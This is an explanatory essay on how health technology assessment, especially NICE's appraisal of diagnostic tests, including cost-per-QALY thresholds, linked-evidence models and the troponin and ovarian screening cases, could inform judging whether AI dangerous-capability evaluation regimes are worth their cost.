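# Judging whether AI evaluation is worth its cost: lessons from health technology assessment of diagnostic tests

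## What it means to ask whether a test is worth having

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the formal appraisal of a drug, a device or a test for its benefits, harms, costs and wider effects. Public agencies carry it out before they decide, or advise a government on, what a health service should pay for. In England that agency is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which says it recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates, around 70 a year. International bodies in the field agreed a definition of HTA in 2020, which the HTA Glossary reproduces in its *health technology assessment* entry. Under that definition, an appraisal can come at any point in a technology's life, so a health service may also ask whether something it has bought for years is still worth paying for.

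Tests are harder to evaluate than drugs, which act directly on the patient. A test produces information, and most of its benefit or harm comes later, through the treatment that a doctor starts or withholds because of the result. Soares, Walker and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing the Value of Diagnostic and Prognostic Tests in Health Technology Assessment*, divide this process into three steps: the test sorts patients into groups, somebody chooses a treatment for each group, and the patients experience the outcomes. Even an accurate test can be worthless if something goes wrong at any of these steps.

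Tests on AI models also help only indirectly. A company or a government institute measures whether a model can do something dangerous, but the measurement protects nobody until someone acts on it. Health economists have long asked whether scans and blood tests do enough good to justify their cost. The same question applies to AI testing, though some parts of their method apply better than others.

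### An accurate screen that saved no lives

The UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening shows that a test can be accurate yet bring little benefit. Between 2001 and 2005, the trial recruited 202,562 women aged 50 to 74. Half received no screening, a quarter had a yearly ultrasound scan, and a quarter had a yearly "multimodal" screen: a blood test for the protein CA-125, followed by an ultrasound scan if a woman's readings suggested a high risk.

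*A Resident's Perspective of Ovarian Cancer*, an overview of the disease, reports that the multimodal screen has a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 99.8%. Sensitivity is the share of true problems that a test detects, and specificity is the share of sound cases that it correctly clears. Both figures are high, yet only 43.3% of the women with a positive result had the cancer, because the disease is rare. The three percentages imply about 17 cancers in every 10,000 women screened. The screen would find 15 of them and miss the other 2, giving those women false reassurance, and it would raise about 20 false alarms among the 9,983 women without the cancer.

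*Tumour stage, treatment, and survival of women with high-grade serous tubo-ovarian cancer* reports the results of the screening, with follow-up to June 2020. Doctors diagnosed fewer cancers at an advanced stage in the multimodal group than among unscreened women, but deaths did not fall. Women went through false alarms and the health service paid for the screening, without the gain in survival it was meant to provide.

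A test can also fail because it doesn't change treatment. Soares and colleagues give an example in which 60% of patients have an invented disease. They measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health or its equivalent, such as two years at half of full health. Treatment raises a sick patient's prospects from 1.0 QALY to 1.8 and lowers a healthy patient's from 2.0 to 1.4. If doctors treat everyone without testing, the average is 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 1.4 = 1.64 QALYs. If they test everyone and still treat everyone, the average falls to 1.63, because the test itself reduces health by 0.01 QALY and doesn't change treatment. If they treat only the patients who test positive, the average rises to 1.666, so the test is worth 0.026 QALY per patient. A perfect test with no cost or side effects would be worth 0.24 QALY per patient, about nine times as much, and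 no test for this disease could be worth more than that while the treatment stays the same.

### The six levels of efficacy

Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, arranged the evidence for a scan on six levels. Level 1, technical efficacy, concerns the quality of the images. Level 2, diagnostic accuracy, concerns the sensitivity and specificity of the readings. Level 3, diagnostic thinking, concerns whether the information changes the referring doctor's view of what is wrong. Level 4, therapeutic efficacy, concerns whether it also changes the plan for the patient. Level 5, patient outcome efficacy, concerns whether patients live longer or better. Level 6, societal efficacy, concerns the costs and benefits for society as a whole.

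Success at each level is necessary but not sufficient for success at the levels above it. The ovarian screen did well at level 2 but failed at level 5. *Radiology in the era of value-based healthcare*, a joint statement by six radiology societies, reports a general view that a scan begins to add value for patients only at level 4.

Up to level 5, the evidence concerns only the person being scanned. Level 6 also covers the taxpayer or insurer who pays, patients who wait longer because a radiologist is busy with the new scans, and patients elsewhere whose treatment loses its funding. A test can therefore fail at level 6 even if it helps everyone who has it.

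### Costs, QALYs and displaced care

Suppose that giving 1,000 people a new test costs £360,000 more than current practice and yields 20 more QALYs. *Cost–effectiveness analysis* (2016), a book chapter, explains that the decision is easy when a test costs less and does more good, or costs more and does harm. This test costs more and does more good, so we need a further rule to decide whether it is worth having.

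The usual starting point is the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER), which is the extra cost of an option divided by the extra QALYs it yields, both relative to a comparator (whatever would happen without the option). Here the ICER is £360,000 ÷ 20, or £18,000 per QALY. The ratio depends heavily on the comparator. Garber (1999), in *Advances in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Health Interventions*, points out that a treatment can show a favourable ratio against a placebo even when it is worse in every respect than treatments already in common use.

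To interpret an ICER, an agency compares it with a cost-effectiveness threshold, the cost per QALY above which the agency needs special reasons to recommend a technology. For many years NICE used a range of £20,000 to £30,000. In April 2026 it moved to £25,000 to £35,000 for its technology appraisals, the programme through which it assesses medicines and some other products. The imagined test, at £18,000 per QALY, passes under either range.

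It is less clear whether the test should pass. A health service with a fixed budget has to take the £360,000 from other uses. The opportunity cost is the benefit that the same money, staff or time would have produced elsewhere. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, estimate that producing one more QALY in the National Health Service costs about £13,000. At that rate, the £360,000 would have produced 27.7 QALYs elsewhere, compared with 20 from the test.

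Net benefit is benefits minus costs and harms, all expressed in the same unit. In money, it is the number of extra QALYs times the value of a QALY, minus the extra cost. If a QALY is valued at £20,000, the test has a net benefit of 20 × £20,000 − £360,000 = £40,000. If a QALY is valued at £13,000, the net benefit is −£100,000, equivalent to a loss of 7.7 QALYs, so the verdict changes even though the facts about the test are the same.

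Vallejo-Torres and colleagues argue that if the aim is population health, the only valid threshold is one that reflects opportunity cost. Citing press reports and parliamentary statements, they attribute the recent rise in the threshold to pressure from the US government and drug companies, and they find no evidence to support it. NICE holds that in a tax-funded service the government rightly decides how much to spend, and it expects to approve three to five more medicines a year. A government may choose to spend more on new medicines, but unless it also enlarges the budget, other patients lose services, and nobody can identify those patients.

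Even a correct net benefit doesn't account for who gains and who loses. Garber traces the rule to the compensation principle, under which a project should go ahead if and only if its net benefits are positive, since the winners could then compensate the losers. In practice they are unlikely to do so, and he concedes that people who share the costs but not the benefits end up worse off. *Cost–effectiveness analysis* notes a similar simplification in the standard calculation, which counts a QALY the same whether the person who receives it is rich or poor, young or old.

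### How rarely the evidence reaches level 6

In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) examined how far up the hierarchy the evidence goes for 100 commercial AI products for radiology. All had a CE mark, the certification that a medical device needs for sale in Europe. They found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of the products. The other 36 had 237 papers between them, and 18 products had evidence at level 3 or above.

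*Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same main title, extended the count to 173 products and 421 further papers, up to March 2023. By then 66% of the products had some peer-reviewed support, and 31% had support at level 3 or above. The supplement's breakdown by level is less encouraging.

| Level | Papers in the first review (of 237) | Papers added by March 2023 (of 421) |
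|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical efficacy | 54 (22.8%) | 128 (30.4%) |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | 153 (64.6%) | 241 (57.2%) |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | 37 (15.6%) | 67 (15.9%) |
| 4. Therapeutic efficacy | 14 (5.9%) | 28 (6.7%) |
| 5. Patient outcome | 9 (3.8%) | 10 (2.4%) |
| 6. Societal efficacy | 4 (1.7%) | 9 (2.1%) |

One paper can count at several levels, so the columns add up to more than the number of papers. This also explains a discrepancy between the reviews. Van Leeuwen and colleagues reported 64 papers at level 3 or above, which is the sum of the four upper levels in the first column, while the follow-up counts each paper once and reports 53.

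Economic analyses made up about 2% of the papers in both periods. A paper counts at level 6 if it contains an economic analysis, whatever the analysis found, so some of the 13 papers in the bottom row may have concluded that the software was not worth its cost. The reviewers may also have missed appraisals that health agencies published as reports, because they looked for peer-reviewed articles in English, mainly through PubMed and vendors' websites.

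Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, a review of 16 products that analyse lung nodules, covering literature up to January 2025. Of the 60 studies they found, 42 assessed diagnostic accuracy, one assessed treatment decisions, and none measured patient outcomes or effects on society. Health services have not waited for studies of these outcomes. The United Kingdom's lung check programme already uses AI as a second or concurrent reader, and a 2024 German regulation makes computer-assisted detection compulsory for every screening scan.

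*Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* explains that researchers accept accuracy as a stand-in for patient outcomes partly because they take the benefit of treatment for granted, though it often does not follow. Stopping at accuracy can also be reasonable. Van Leeuwen and colleagues see no general answer to what level of evidence is needed. Where software takes over a measurement that a radiologist would otherwise make, they think that proof of accuracy may be enough and that further trials may only raise the price. This seems right as long as the measurement already leads to good decisions, but we can't assume that of a new kind of test with no settled practice behind it.

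### An AI evaluation regime as the thing to appraise

Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models are a new kind of test in this sense. An evaluation regime consists of the tests, the rule for who runs them and when, and the decisions that follow from the results. An appraisal should cover all three, just as an appraisal of a scan has to include the treatment it leads to.

A hypothetical regime for dangerous cyber capability requires outsiders to test each new model before its developer releases it. The testers give the model tasks such as finding an unknown flaw in a program or breaking into a mock company network without human help. If it succeeds on more than an agreed share of them, the developer must either add safeguards that the testers fail to defeat or hold the model back.

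Sensitivity here is the share of dangerous models that the tests catch, and specificity is the share of harmless models that they clear. A false negative lets a model that can help with serious attacks reach the public, while a false positive delays the release of a harmless model that people would have put to good use.

The hierarchy fits this regime reasonably well at the lower levels. Level 1 evidence would show that the tests give stable results when testers repeat them, and level 2 evidence would show that the scores separate models that could assist a real attack from models that could not. Level 3 would require the results to change what the developer believes about the model, and level 4 would require them to change what it does about the release. The hierarchy begins to fit less well at level 5, because the outcome that matters lies outside the model being tested. A patient usually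 stands to gain from her own test, but a cyber test protects other people, such as the customers of a bank or the patients of a hospital that an attacker would otherwise have struck.

At level 6 the question is whether the regime's benefits to society outweigh its burdens. Answering it requires at least rough ranges for the testers' time and computing, the benefits users forgo while a model's release is delayed, and the damage from attacks that the regime prevents. The answer must compare all of these with what developers would have done without the rule, because the regime adds no benefit when a company would have run the same tests and acted on them in the same way anyway.

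## How NICE appraises a diagnostic test

NICE set up its Diagnostics Assessment Programme in 2009 for tests that could not be judged by comparing costs alone. Comparing costs is enough when a new device does the same job as an old one for less money. But a new test usually changes which patients receive treatment and when, so NICE has to weigh the effect on their health as well as the price.

In July 2025 NICE merged this programme with those for medical devices and interventional procedures (treatments that involve an incision, a puncture or the use of energy such as radiation). The combined HealthTech programme also covers digital products, including AI. NICE (2025) sets out the rules in its *HealthTech programme manual*, which it updated in December 2025.

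The manual describes three kinds of appraisal. An early-use appraisal covers promising products that have little supporting evidence. A routine-use appraisal assesses whether the whole National Health Service (NHS) should adopt a product. An existing-use appraisal compares similar products that the NHS already buys, often to determine whether the more expensive ones justify their price. The routine-use appraisal follows the fullest procedure, and the other two use shortened or adapted versions of it.

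Tests that NICE recommends have not always reached patients. Local health services must by law fund the medicines that NICE recommends in a technology appraisal, but not the tests it recommends in ordinary diagnostics guidance, so a test can be available in one area and not in the next. In February 2026 NICE announced the National HealthTech Access Programme, which changes this for a few products. According to Digital Health's *NICE announces National HealthTech Access Programme*, these products will go through technology appraisal, and the NHS will then pay for them everywhere, as it does for medicines. The first topics are capsule sponge tests for cancer of the oesophagus and AI tools that look for prostate and breast cancer in images of tissue samples. NICE told its board that the programme would start "selective and small in scale", so most tests will still go through the ordinary HealthTech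 procedure.

### From scope to recommendation

NICE begins by writing a scope, which sets the question the appraisal will answer. IBTimes UK's *Can a 7-Minute Cancer Sponge Test Replace Invasive Endoscopy Procedures?* (2026) describes an example of a diagnostic test, the capsule sponge. The patient swallows a capsule on a thread, and the capsule dissolves in the stomach and releases a sponge. A health worker then pulls the sponge up through the oesophagus, where it collects cells for a laboratory to examine.

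A scope defines the population as precisely as possible. For the sponge, this could be people who have persistent acid reflux and several risk factors for cancer. The scope also describes the intervention, which for a test includes both the product and how it will be used. It can specify who will carry out the test, which result counts as positive and what doctors will do with the information.

NICE compares a new test with established NHS practice, which may be no test at all. It would compare the sponge with an endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera down the patient's throat. NICE asks for an accurate description of current care, including its problems. If patients now wait months for an endoscopy, the appraisal should compare the sponge with an endoscopy after that wait.

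The scope then lists the outcomes to look for, such as survival, time to diagnosis or anxiety. NICE chooses them because they matter to the decision, whether or not anyone has collected data on them, so a company can't limit the appraisal to accuracy just because that is all it has studied. The last element is the value proposition, the claim about how the test will do good. For the sponge, the claim is that a quick test outside hospital will pick out the people who need an endoscopy and spare the others the procedure.

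| Stage | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | NICE defines the question and consults on it if parts remain unsettled | About 10 weeks |
| Assessment | NICE or an external group reviews the evidence and usually builds an economic model | 12 to 30 weeks |
| Committee meeting | The committee discusses the evidence and agrees draft guidance | No set time |
| Consultation | Companies, patient groups and the public comment on the draft | 15 working days |
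| Resolution | Stakeholders can report factual errors or a breach of procedure | 21 days to make a request |

These times total 28 to 46 weeks, not including the committee's meetings and drafting. NICE treats them as illustrative and extends the assessment when there is more evidence than it expected.

For a test with a large or complicated body of evidence, NICE commissions an external assessment group to write the assessment report. Companies answer requests for information, but they do not submit their own case. They can also send in unpublished studies, or an economic model if NICE can run it and inspect its code. A company cannot have its product removed from an appraisal just by asking. If it withholds information or a price, NICE continues the appraisal without them, and the resulting uncertainty can count against the product.

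The companies then have 10 working days to look for factual errors in the external group's report. NICE also offers them a working copy of the economic model. This gives them a fair chance to find mistakes while the external group remains responsible for the analysis.

The committee discusses the report with up to about ten experts, who can include doctors, engineers and people with the condition. The experts answer questions at the meeting but leave before the committee decides in private. NICE then publishes the draft guidance for comment and doesn't normally accept new evidence after that. If the comments would not change the recommendations, the chair can decide a second meeting is unnecessary.

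Anyone who still objects to the guidance can use NICE's resolution process, which covers breaches of NICE's published procedure and factual errors, such as a misquoted statistic. It does not cover disagreements about how to interpret a study, so an objector has no remedy within NICE if the committee preferred one statistic to another because it thought the first more reliable. Products that go through technology appraisal have the standard appeal process that NICE uses for medicines.

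The committee can end a routine-use appraisal by recommending the test, rejecting it, calling for more research before the NHS pays for it or, in exceptional cases, allowing its use for a fixed period while the company collects more evidence. It can also limit a recommendation to certain patients, to staff with particular training or to places where the rest of the care is available.

### Linking a test result to a health outcome

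The ideal evidence would come from a trial that assigned some patients to the new test and others to current practice, then followed both groups to see which lived longer or better. NICE accepts such trials but describes them as unusual for tests. Where no trial has measured the final outcome, NICE requires a linked-evidence model, which combines separate data on the test's accuracy, doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes. Analysts must specify each link and justify it with data or with an argument for their assumption.

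The capsule sponge trial that IBTimes UK describes shows why several links are necessary. Of 1,654 people who swallowed the sponge, 231 tested positive. Of these, 221 had an endoscopy, and doctors diagnosed 131 of them (about 59%) with cancer or with Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that raises the risk of cancer.

These numbers are not enough to estimate the sponge's sensitivity, because they don't include how many of the other 1,423 people had a condition it missed. They also don't show how many of the 131 lived longer because of the diagnosis. Modellers would have to take those figures from other studies, and add what doctors do after a diagnosis, how well the treatment works and how often it causes harm.

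A test's measured accuracy depends on the score at which the laboratory calls a sample positive. Lowering that score catches more true cases but raises more false alarms, so sensitivity goes up as specificity goes down. Studies that use different cut-off scores can therefore report quite different figures for the same test, and a simple average of those figures may not match the test's accuracy at any cut-off. NICE asks analysts to choose a statistical method that allows for this and to justify the choice.

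NICE also says that analysts should not normally use evidence on one company's product to support a rival product, even if the two do similar things. They may use evidence on an earlier version of the same product, but the report must discuss whether it still applies.

NICE sets a fairly low standard for linking an intermediate result to a final outcome. It will accept a biologically plausible link as a basis for modelling, although stronger evidence gives the committee more confidence. A model of ovarian cancer screening that linked earlier diagnosis to longer survival could have met this standard, but would probably have predicted a benefit that the trial did not find.

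Requiring analysts to write down each link shows the committee where this kind of mistake could be, although it doesn't prevent one. The analysts have to flag strong assumptions, ask relevant experts to check them and, where possible, rerun the model with other values. When they need a number that nobody has measured, NICE prefers them to get it from experts using a formal elicitation method. The report must also describe any effects the model leaves out and discuss how they might change the result.

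### How the committee weighs the result

For HealthTech guidance, the manual keeps the range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. The committee generally considers a test cost-effective if its ICER is below £20,000. Above that figure, it also considers how certain the estimate is, whether the calculation has missed important benefits or social considerations, and whether the test would affect health inequalities. A test above £30,000 can still pass, but the case for it has to be stronger as the ICER rises, particularly beyond that figure.

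The committee demands better evidence when a mistake would be expensive or dangerous. A test that the NHS would offer to millions of people needs a more certain estimate than one for a few hundred. The committee can also accept weaker evidence for a rare disease, where a larger study may never be feasible.

Some new tests cost less than current practice but are slightly worse for health. Suppose one saves £300,000 and loses 10 QALYs. It saves £30,000 for each QALY lost, so here a higher ratio favours the test. If the NHS can produce a QALY elsewhere for £20,000, the savings will buy 15 QALYs, and the population gains 5 overall. NICE applies the same range to these cases, although the patients who lose health may find the exchange hard to accept.

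Software raises a further problem because a new version may soon replace the one the committee appraised. The manual's answer is to calculate a switching value, the value of an uncertain input at which the recommendation would change. If an AI tool for reading scans is worth its price only while its sensitivity stays above 85%, the guidance can state that figure as a condition for later versions. NICE then doesn't have to do a full appraisal of every update, but this works only if someone measures the sensitivity again for each one.

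### Which threshold applies to diagnostics

NICE uses the higher range of £25,000 to £35,000, which the government announced in December 2025, only in technology appraisals. These include tests in the access programme, but most diagnostic tests go through the ordinary HealthTech procedure, where the old range still applies.

In a technology appraisal, the committee would generally consider a test with an ICER of £24,000 cost-effective, because that is below the lower limit for appraisals. In the ordinary procedure, the same test is £4,000 above the lower limit, so the committee needs additional reasons to approve it. Both decisions draw on the same health budget, so it is hard to find an economic reason for treating the test differently.

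In slides for its board, NICE (2025) proposed to use the new figures as a single range for all its guidance and said it was waiting for the government to decide. The government chose a narrower change, as the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) explains. New regulations give ministers the power to set the threshold for technology appraisals and for treatments of very rare diseases, and the department left NICE in charge of its other methods.

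The department had consulted on whether the power should cover all NICE guidance that makes recommendations on spending. Of 203 respondents, 34% agreed and 53% disagreed, but 89% of those answering for a business agreed. Many who disagreed objected to ministers setting the threshold at all, so they did not necessarily want separate ranges for medicines and tests. *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, from the Office of Health Economics, argues that the change should apply to devices and digital products as well as medicines. This would make the system more consistent, but it would only be an improvement if the higher threshold is right.

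### What the diagnostics committee decided in practice

By March 2018 the old diagnostics programme had published 30 evaluations. In eight of them the committee concluded it had too little evidence to decide. The other 22 contained 91 decision problems, since one evaluation can cover several tests or several ways of using them. The committee recommended the test in 52 cases, rejected it in 15 and restricted it to research in 24.

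These decisions were consistent with a threshold of £20,000 per QALY in 67 of the 91 cases (73.6%). Additional considerations partly explain why the committee rejected some tests below £20,000. It had noted more considerations in favour of current practice for those tests than for the ones it approved. Above £20,000, the number of additional considerations was similar whether the committee approved or rejected the test. However, a simple count may miss the reason for a decision, because it gives a minor inconvenience the same weight as a serious doubt about the evidence.

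The 73.6% figure probably overstates how decisive the threshold was. It is based on the ICER that the committee considered most plausible, and a committee that already favours a test may find the lower estimates more convincing. The 91 cases are also not independent, because they come from only 22 evaluations and many must have shared a model and a meeting. Still, the committee departed from the £20,000 threshold in about a quarter of cases, so a company or a patient group could not have reliably predicted its decisions from the ICER alone.

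### The dispute over where the threshold should lie

Vallejo-Torres and colleagues trace NICE's original range to the judgement of the people who built up the agency in its early years, when nobody had measured what the NHS gives up when it pays for something new. For this opportunity cost, they use an estimate of about £13,000 per QALY from work that Claxton, Martin and colleagues published in 2015.

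That work relied on NHS accounts that divide local spending by type of disease. If areas that spend more on heart disease have fewer deaths from it, after allowing for differences in need, the comparison suggests how much health an extra pound produces, and how much patients lose when a local service has to cut a pound to pay for a new drug or test.

Two steps in this reasoning are open to challenge. Areas with sicker populations tend to spend more, so the analysts have to separate the effect of spending from the effect of illness. They also have to convert deaths into QALYs, although much NHS care relieves pain or disability without preventing a death. A different assumption about how spending affects quality of life would produce a different threshold.

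Vallejo-Torres and colleagues reply that later studies, using other methods and data, also put the cost of a QALY well below £20,000. The agreement is reassuring, but all three studies they cite share authors with the original one, so they are a weaker check than studies by independent teams would be.

Supporters of a higher threshold often point out that the £20,000 to £30,000 range stayed the same for many years while prices rose. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues object that the threshold depends on which services the NHS would cut and how much good those services do, and neither has to follow the general price level. They add that raising an old figure in line with inflation makes sense only if the figure was originally correct.

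Another argument for higher prices is that they would encourage drug companies to invest in Britain and develop new treatments. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues consider these benefits largely unproven and weigh them against a forecast of the harm. If new medicines cost the NHS an extra £1 billion a year, the forecast is about 4,500 more deaths and a loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs annually, or roughly £8,300 per QALY. The 2015 estimate of £13,000 per QALY also implies harm, but a smaller loss of about 77,000 QALYs.

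*15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reports an estimate by the drug companies' trade association of how many people could benefit from new medicines. The estimate leaves out the patients who lose services.

For diagnostic tests, the disagreement matters most when the ICER is between about £13,000 and £30,000, because NICE's range and the lower estimate can lead to opposite decisions there.

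### Australia's approach

Australia's Medical Services Advisory Committee (MSAC) makes similar decisions without a published threshold. It advises the federal health minister on whether Medicare, the public insurance scheme, should pay for a test or procedure. Like NICE, it compares the new test with current practice and accepts linked evidence when no trial has followed patients from the test to the final outcome. MSAC considers cost per QALY alongside the strength of the evidence, the need for the test and the total cost to the public budget. Without a published threshold, the committee can judge each case on its merits and avoid a public argument over a single number, but it is harder to hold to account because outsiders have no stated figure to check its decisions against.

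## Calculating the cost-effectiveness of a test

An appraisal of a test usually starts from a decision tree, a diagram of everything that can happen to a patient under each option. The analyst gives every path through the tree a probability, a cost and a number of QALYs. For each option, the analyst then multiplies each path's cost and QALYs by its probability and adds up the results to get the average cost and average QALYs per patient. The ICER is the difference in average cost between two options divided by the difference in average QALYs.

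### Building the decision tree

The tree's first branches are the health service's options, such as an old test and a new one. Each option then divides into patients who are ill and patients who are well. Doctors don't know which patients are in which group, but this division comes before the test result because treatment helps or harms a patient depending on whether she is ill, not on her test result. The next branches separate correct results from incorrect ones, using the test's sensitivity for ill patients and its specificity for well ones. The last branches separate patients who receive treatment from those who don't, and each path ends in an outcome.

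Soares and colleagues argue that the first division should also include options without a test and different ways of combining tests. In their invented example, the new test alone gives an average of 1.666 QALYs, and a definitive test for everyone gives 1.68. Giving everyone the new test first, and the definitive test only to patients who test negative, gives 1.734, so an analyst who compared only the two single tests would have missed the best option.

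Suppose 1,000 patients come to a clinic and 10% of them are ill. The old test costs £20 and has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. The new test costs £100 and has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Doctors treat everyone who tests positive. Treating an ill patient gains 0.5 QALY and costs £2,000, while a false positive loses 0.02 QALY and costs £500.

| Group | Old test | New test | Effect per patient |
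|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, tests positive | 70 | 90 | Gains 0.5 QALY, costs £2,000 |
| Ill, tests negative | 30 | 10 | No treatment |
| Well, tests positive | 90 | 180 | Loses 0.02 QALY, costs £500 |
| Well, tests negative | 810 | 720 | No treatment |

The new test finds 20 more cases, which gains 10 QALYs. It also produces 90 more false positives, which lose 1.8 QALYs, so the net gain is 8.2. The tests cost £80,000 more, the additional treatment costs £40,000 and the additional false positives cost £45,000, a total of £165,000. The ICER is £165,000 ÷ 8.2, or about £20,100 per QALY. More than half of the extra cost arises after the test, so the price of the test alone would understate what it costs the health service.

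The same calculation works for any two tests of this kind. For each patient tested:

Extra QALYs = p × (Se₂ − Se₁) × G − (1 − p) × (Sp₁ − Sp₂) × L

Extra cost = (K₂ − K₁) + p × (Se₂ − Se₁) × T + (1 − p) × (Sp₁ − Sp₂) × F

Here p is the prevalence, the share of patients who are ill. Se, Sp and K are the sensitivity, specificity and price of the old test (1) and the new one (2). Treating an ill patient gains G QALYs and costs T, and each false positive loses L QALYs and costs F.

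Doctors could also treat all 1,000 patients without testing anyone. Compared with treating nobody, this would gain 32 QALYs for £650,000, assuming that treating a well patient has the same effects as a false positive. The old test gains 33.2 QALYs for £205,000. Treating everyone costs more and gains less, so the analyst can discard that option.

If only 5% of the patients are ill, the ICER rises to about £47,600, although neither test has changed. The new test now finds 10 additional cases instead of 20, and the additional false positives rise from 90 to 95 because there are more well patients. The net gain falls by 62%, to 3.1 QALYs. The extra cost falls by only 11%, to £147,500, because the clinic still pays £80 more for each of the 1,000 tests. Below a prevalence of about 2%, the harm from the additional false positives outweighs the benefit of finding more cases. A test can therefore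 be worth its cost in a specialist clinic but not in general practice, where fewer of the patients are ill.

### The appraisal of troponin tests

NICE faced a more complicated version of this problem when it appraised blood tests for heart attacks. Doctors can usually recognise one type of heart attack from an electrocardiogram, but to diagnose the other, NSTEMI, they also need to measure troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Standard troponin tests work best 10 to 12 hours after symptoms begin, so hospitals admit many people just to wait for a second sample. Only about 20% of those admitted with chest pain have had a heart attack.

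High-sensitivity tests detect smaller amounts of troponin and can rule out a heart attack sooner. NICE recommended two of them in 2014 and returned to the subject in 2020, by which time there were more products and ways to use them. NICE's committee paper *High-sensitivity troponin for the early rule out of acute myocardial infarction* (2020) describes over 60 strategies, each combining a product, a sampling timetable and a cut-off level. The external assessment group removed those that were obviously worse than others and those with a sensitivity below 97%, the lowest that clinical experts would accept. This left 21 strategies, using nine products, to compare with standard testing.

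The group's decision tree covered the first 30 days. Patients with a true positive result were treated, while those with a false negative went untreated and had a higher risk of death or another heart attack for a year. Patients with a false positive stayed in hospital longer but were not treated for a heart attack. The group estimated that 12.2% of the patients had an NSTEMI and assumed that standard testing was always right.

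A second model simulated the patients' lives in yearly steps for up to 60 years, during which they could stay stable, have another heart attack or die. The group discounted future costs and QALYs by 3.5% a year, which gives less weight to those further in the future. It used a test price of £2.50 for most products, so the savings had to come mainly from shorter hospital stays. It assumed that standard testing kept patients in hospital for 14 hours before discharge or treatment, and that the new strategies kept them there for 3 to 6 hours.

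The table shows one strategy for each product. The base case is the group's main analysis, and the secondary analysis changes one of its assumptions. All costs and QALYs are averages per patient over a lifetime.

| Product | Samples (hours after arrival) | Sensitivity / specificity | Base case: cost, QALYs | Secondary analysis: cost, QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 0 and 2 | 98% / 83% | £38,625, 12.0768 | £38,077, 11.4725 |
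| VIDAS | 0 and 2 | 98% / 64% | £38,662, 12.0764 | £38,060, 11.4547 |
| Elecsys | 0 and 1 | 98% / 73% | £38,663, 12.0813 | £38,088, 11.4678 |
| ADVIA Centaur | 0 only | 99% / 52% | £38,678, 12.0794 | £38,039, 11.4463 |
| ARCHITECT | 0 and 3 | 99% / 76% | £38,681, 12.0795 | £38,115, 11.4691 |
| Dimension Vista | 0 and 1 | 100% / 66% | £38,688, 12.0825 | £38,092, 11.4627 |
| Atellica | 0 and 3 | 98% / 74% | £38,698, 12.0811 | £38,126, 11.4689 |
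| VITROS | 0 and 1 | 100% / 60% | £38,701, 12.0825 | £38,087, 11.4571 |
| TriageTrue | 0 and 1 | 100% / 66% | £38,721, 12.0825 | £38,126, 11.4627 |
| Standard testing | 0 and 10–12 | 100% / 100% (assumed) | £38,871, 12.0825 | £37,517, 11.3340 |

### Slightly less health for less money

In the base case, all 21 new strategies cost less than standard testing, saving £93 to £246 per patient, but none produces more QALYs. The loss ranges from almost nothing to 0.0061 QALY.

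If a hospital used the Access strategy in the table for 1,000 patients, it would save £246,000 and lose 5.8 QALYs. At £20,000 per QALY, the savings would buy 12.3 QALYs elsewhere in the NHS, a net gain of 6.5. The average loss per patient is about two days in full health, but it falls on those whose heart attack the test misses. At a sensitivity of 98%, these are two or three in every 1,000 people tested.

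Among options that save money but lose health, a higher ICER is better, but the option with the highest ICER isn't always the best choice. The Dimension Vista strategy saves £36.8 million per QALY lost because its health loss is close to zero, while Access saves £42,753 per QALY lost. But Access saves £63 more per patient, and some health services could use that money to gain more health than the extra amount Access loses.

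To choose a strategy, analysts rank the options by cost and compare each with the next cheaper one still worth considering. Westwood, Ramaekers and colleagues (2021) did this for the base case in the assessment group's full report, *High-sensitivity troponin assays for early rule-out of acute myocardial infarction*. Moving from the Access strategy to Elecsys costs another £38 per patient and gains 0.0045 QALY, or £8,455 per QALY. Moving from Elecsys to Dimension Vista costs another £25 and gains 0.0012 QALY, or £20,190 per QALY. Both ratios were calculated from unrounded figures. Going back to standard testing would cost £183 more for a QALY gain too small to show in four decimal places.

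Access is therefore the best choice if a QALY is worth less than £8,455, Elecsys if it is worth between £8,455 and £20,190, and Dimension Vista if it is worth more. The switch from Elecsys to Dimension Vista falls within NICE's range of £20,000 to £30,000, but at £20,000 the choice between them matters little because their net benefits differ by less than £1 per patient.

### The assumption that reversed the result

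The group assumed that standard testing was perfect, so it counted anyone with a negative standard result and a positive high-sensitivity result as a false positive. In the base case, it assumed that these patients had the same prospects as people who tested negative on both. The group called this debatable, because a meta-analysis had found that such patients were more likely to die or have a heart attack. In the secondary analysis, it gave some of them a higher risk and assumed that a positive high-sensitivity result could reduce it.

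Standard testing then changed from the most expensive and most effective option to the cheapest and least effective. The new strategies cost £522 to £622 more per patient and gained 0.0861 to 0.1385 QALYs, with ICERs from £4,043 to £6,148. The committee preferred this analysis because clinical experts said doctors now widely accept the higher risk.

These patients have a higher risk, but that doesn't prove that identifying them reduces it. The *Evidence* chapter of NICE's guidance describes the High-STEACS trial, which introduced a high-sensitivity test in stages at ten Scottish hospitals. The researchers found no difference in later heart attacks or deaths among patients whom the new test reclassified. The committee's preferred analysis therefore includes a benefit that did not appear in this trial.

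Both analyses supported replacing standard testing, so the decision didn't depend on that benefit. In the base case, all 21 strategies saved at least £34,307 for each QALY lost, which is more than the £30,000 at the top of NICE's range. In the secondary analysis, all 21 gained QALYs at extra cost, with ICERs far below £20,000.

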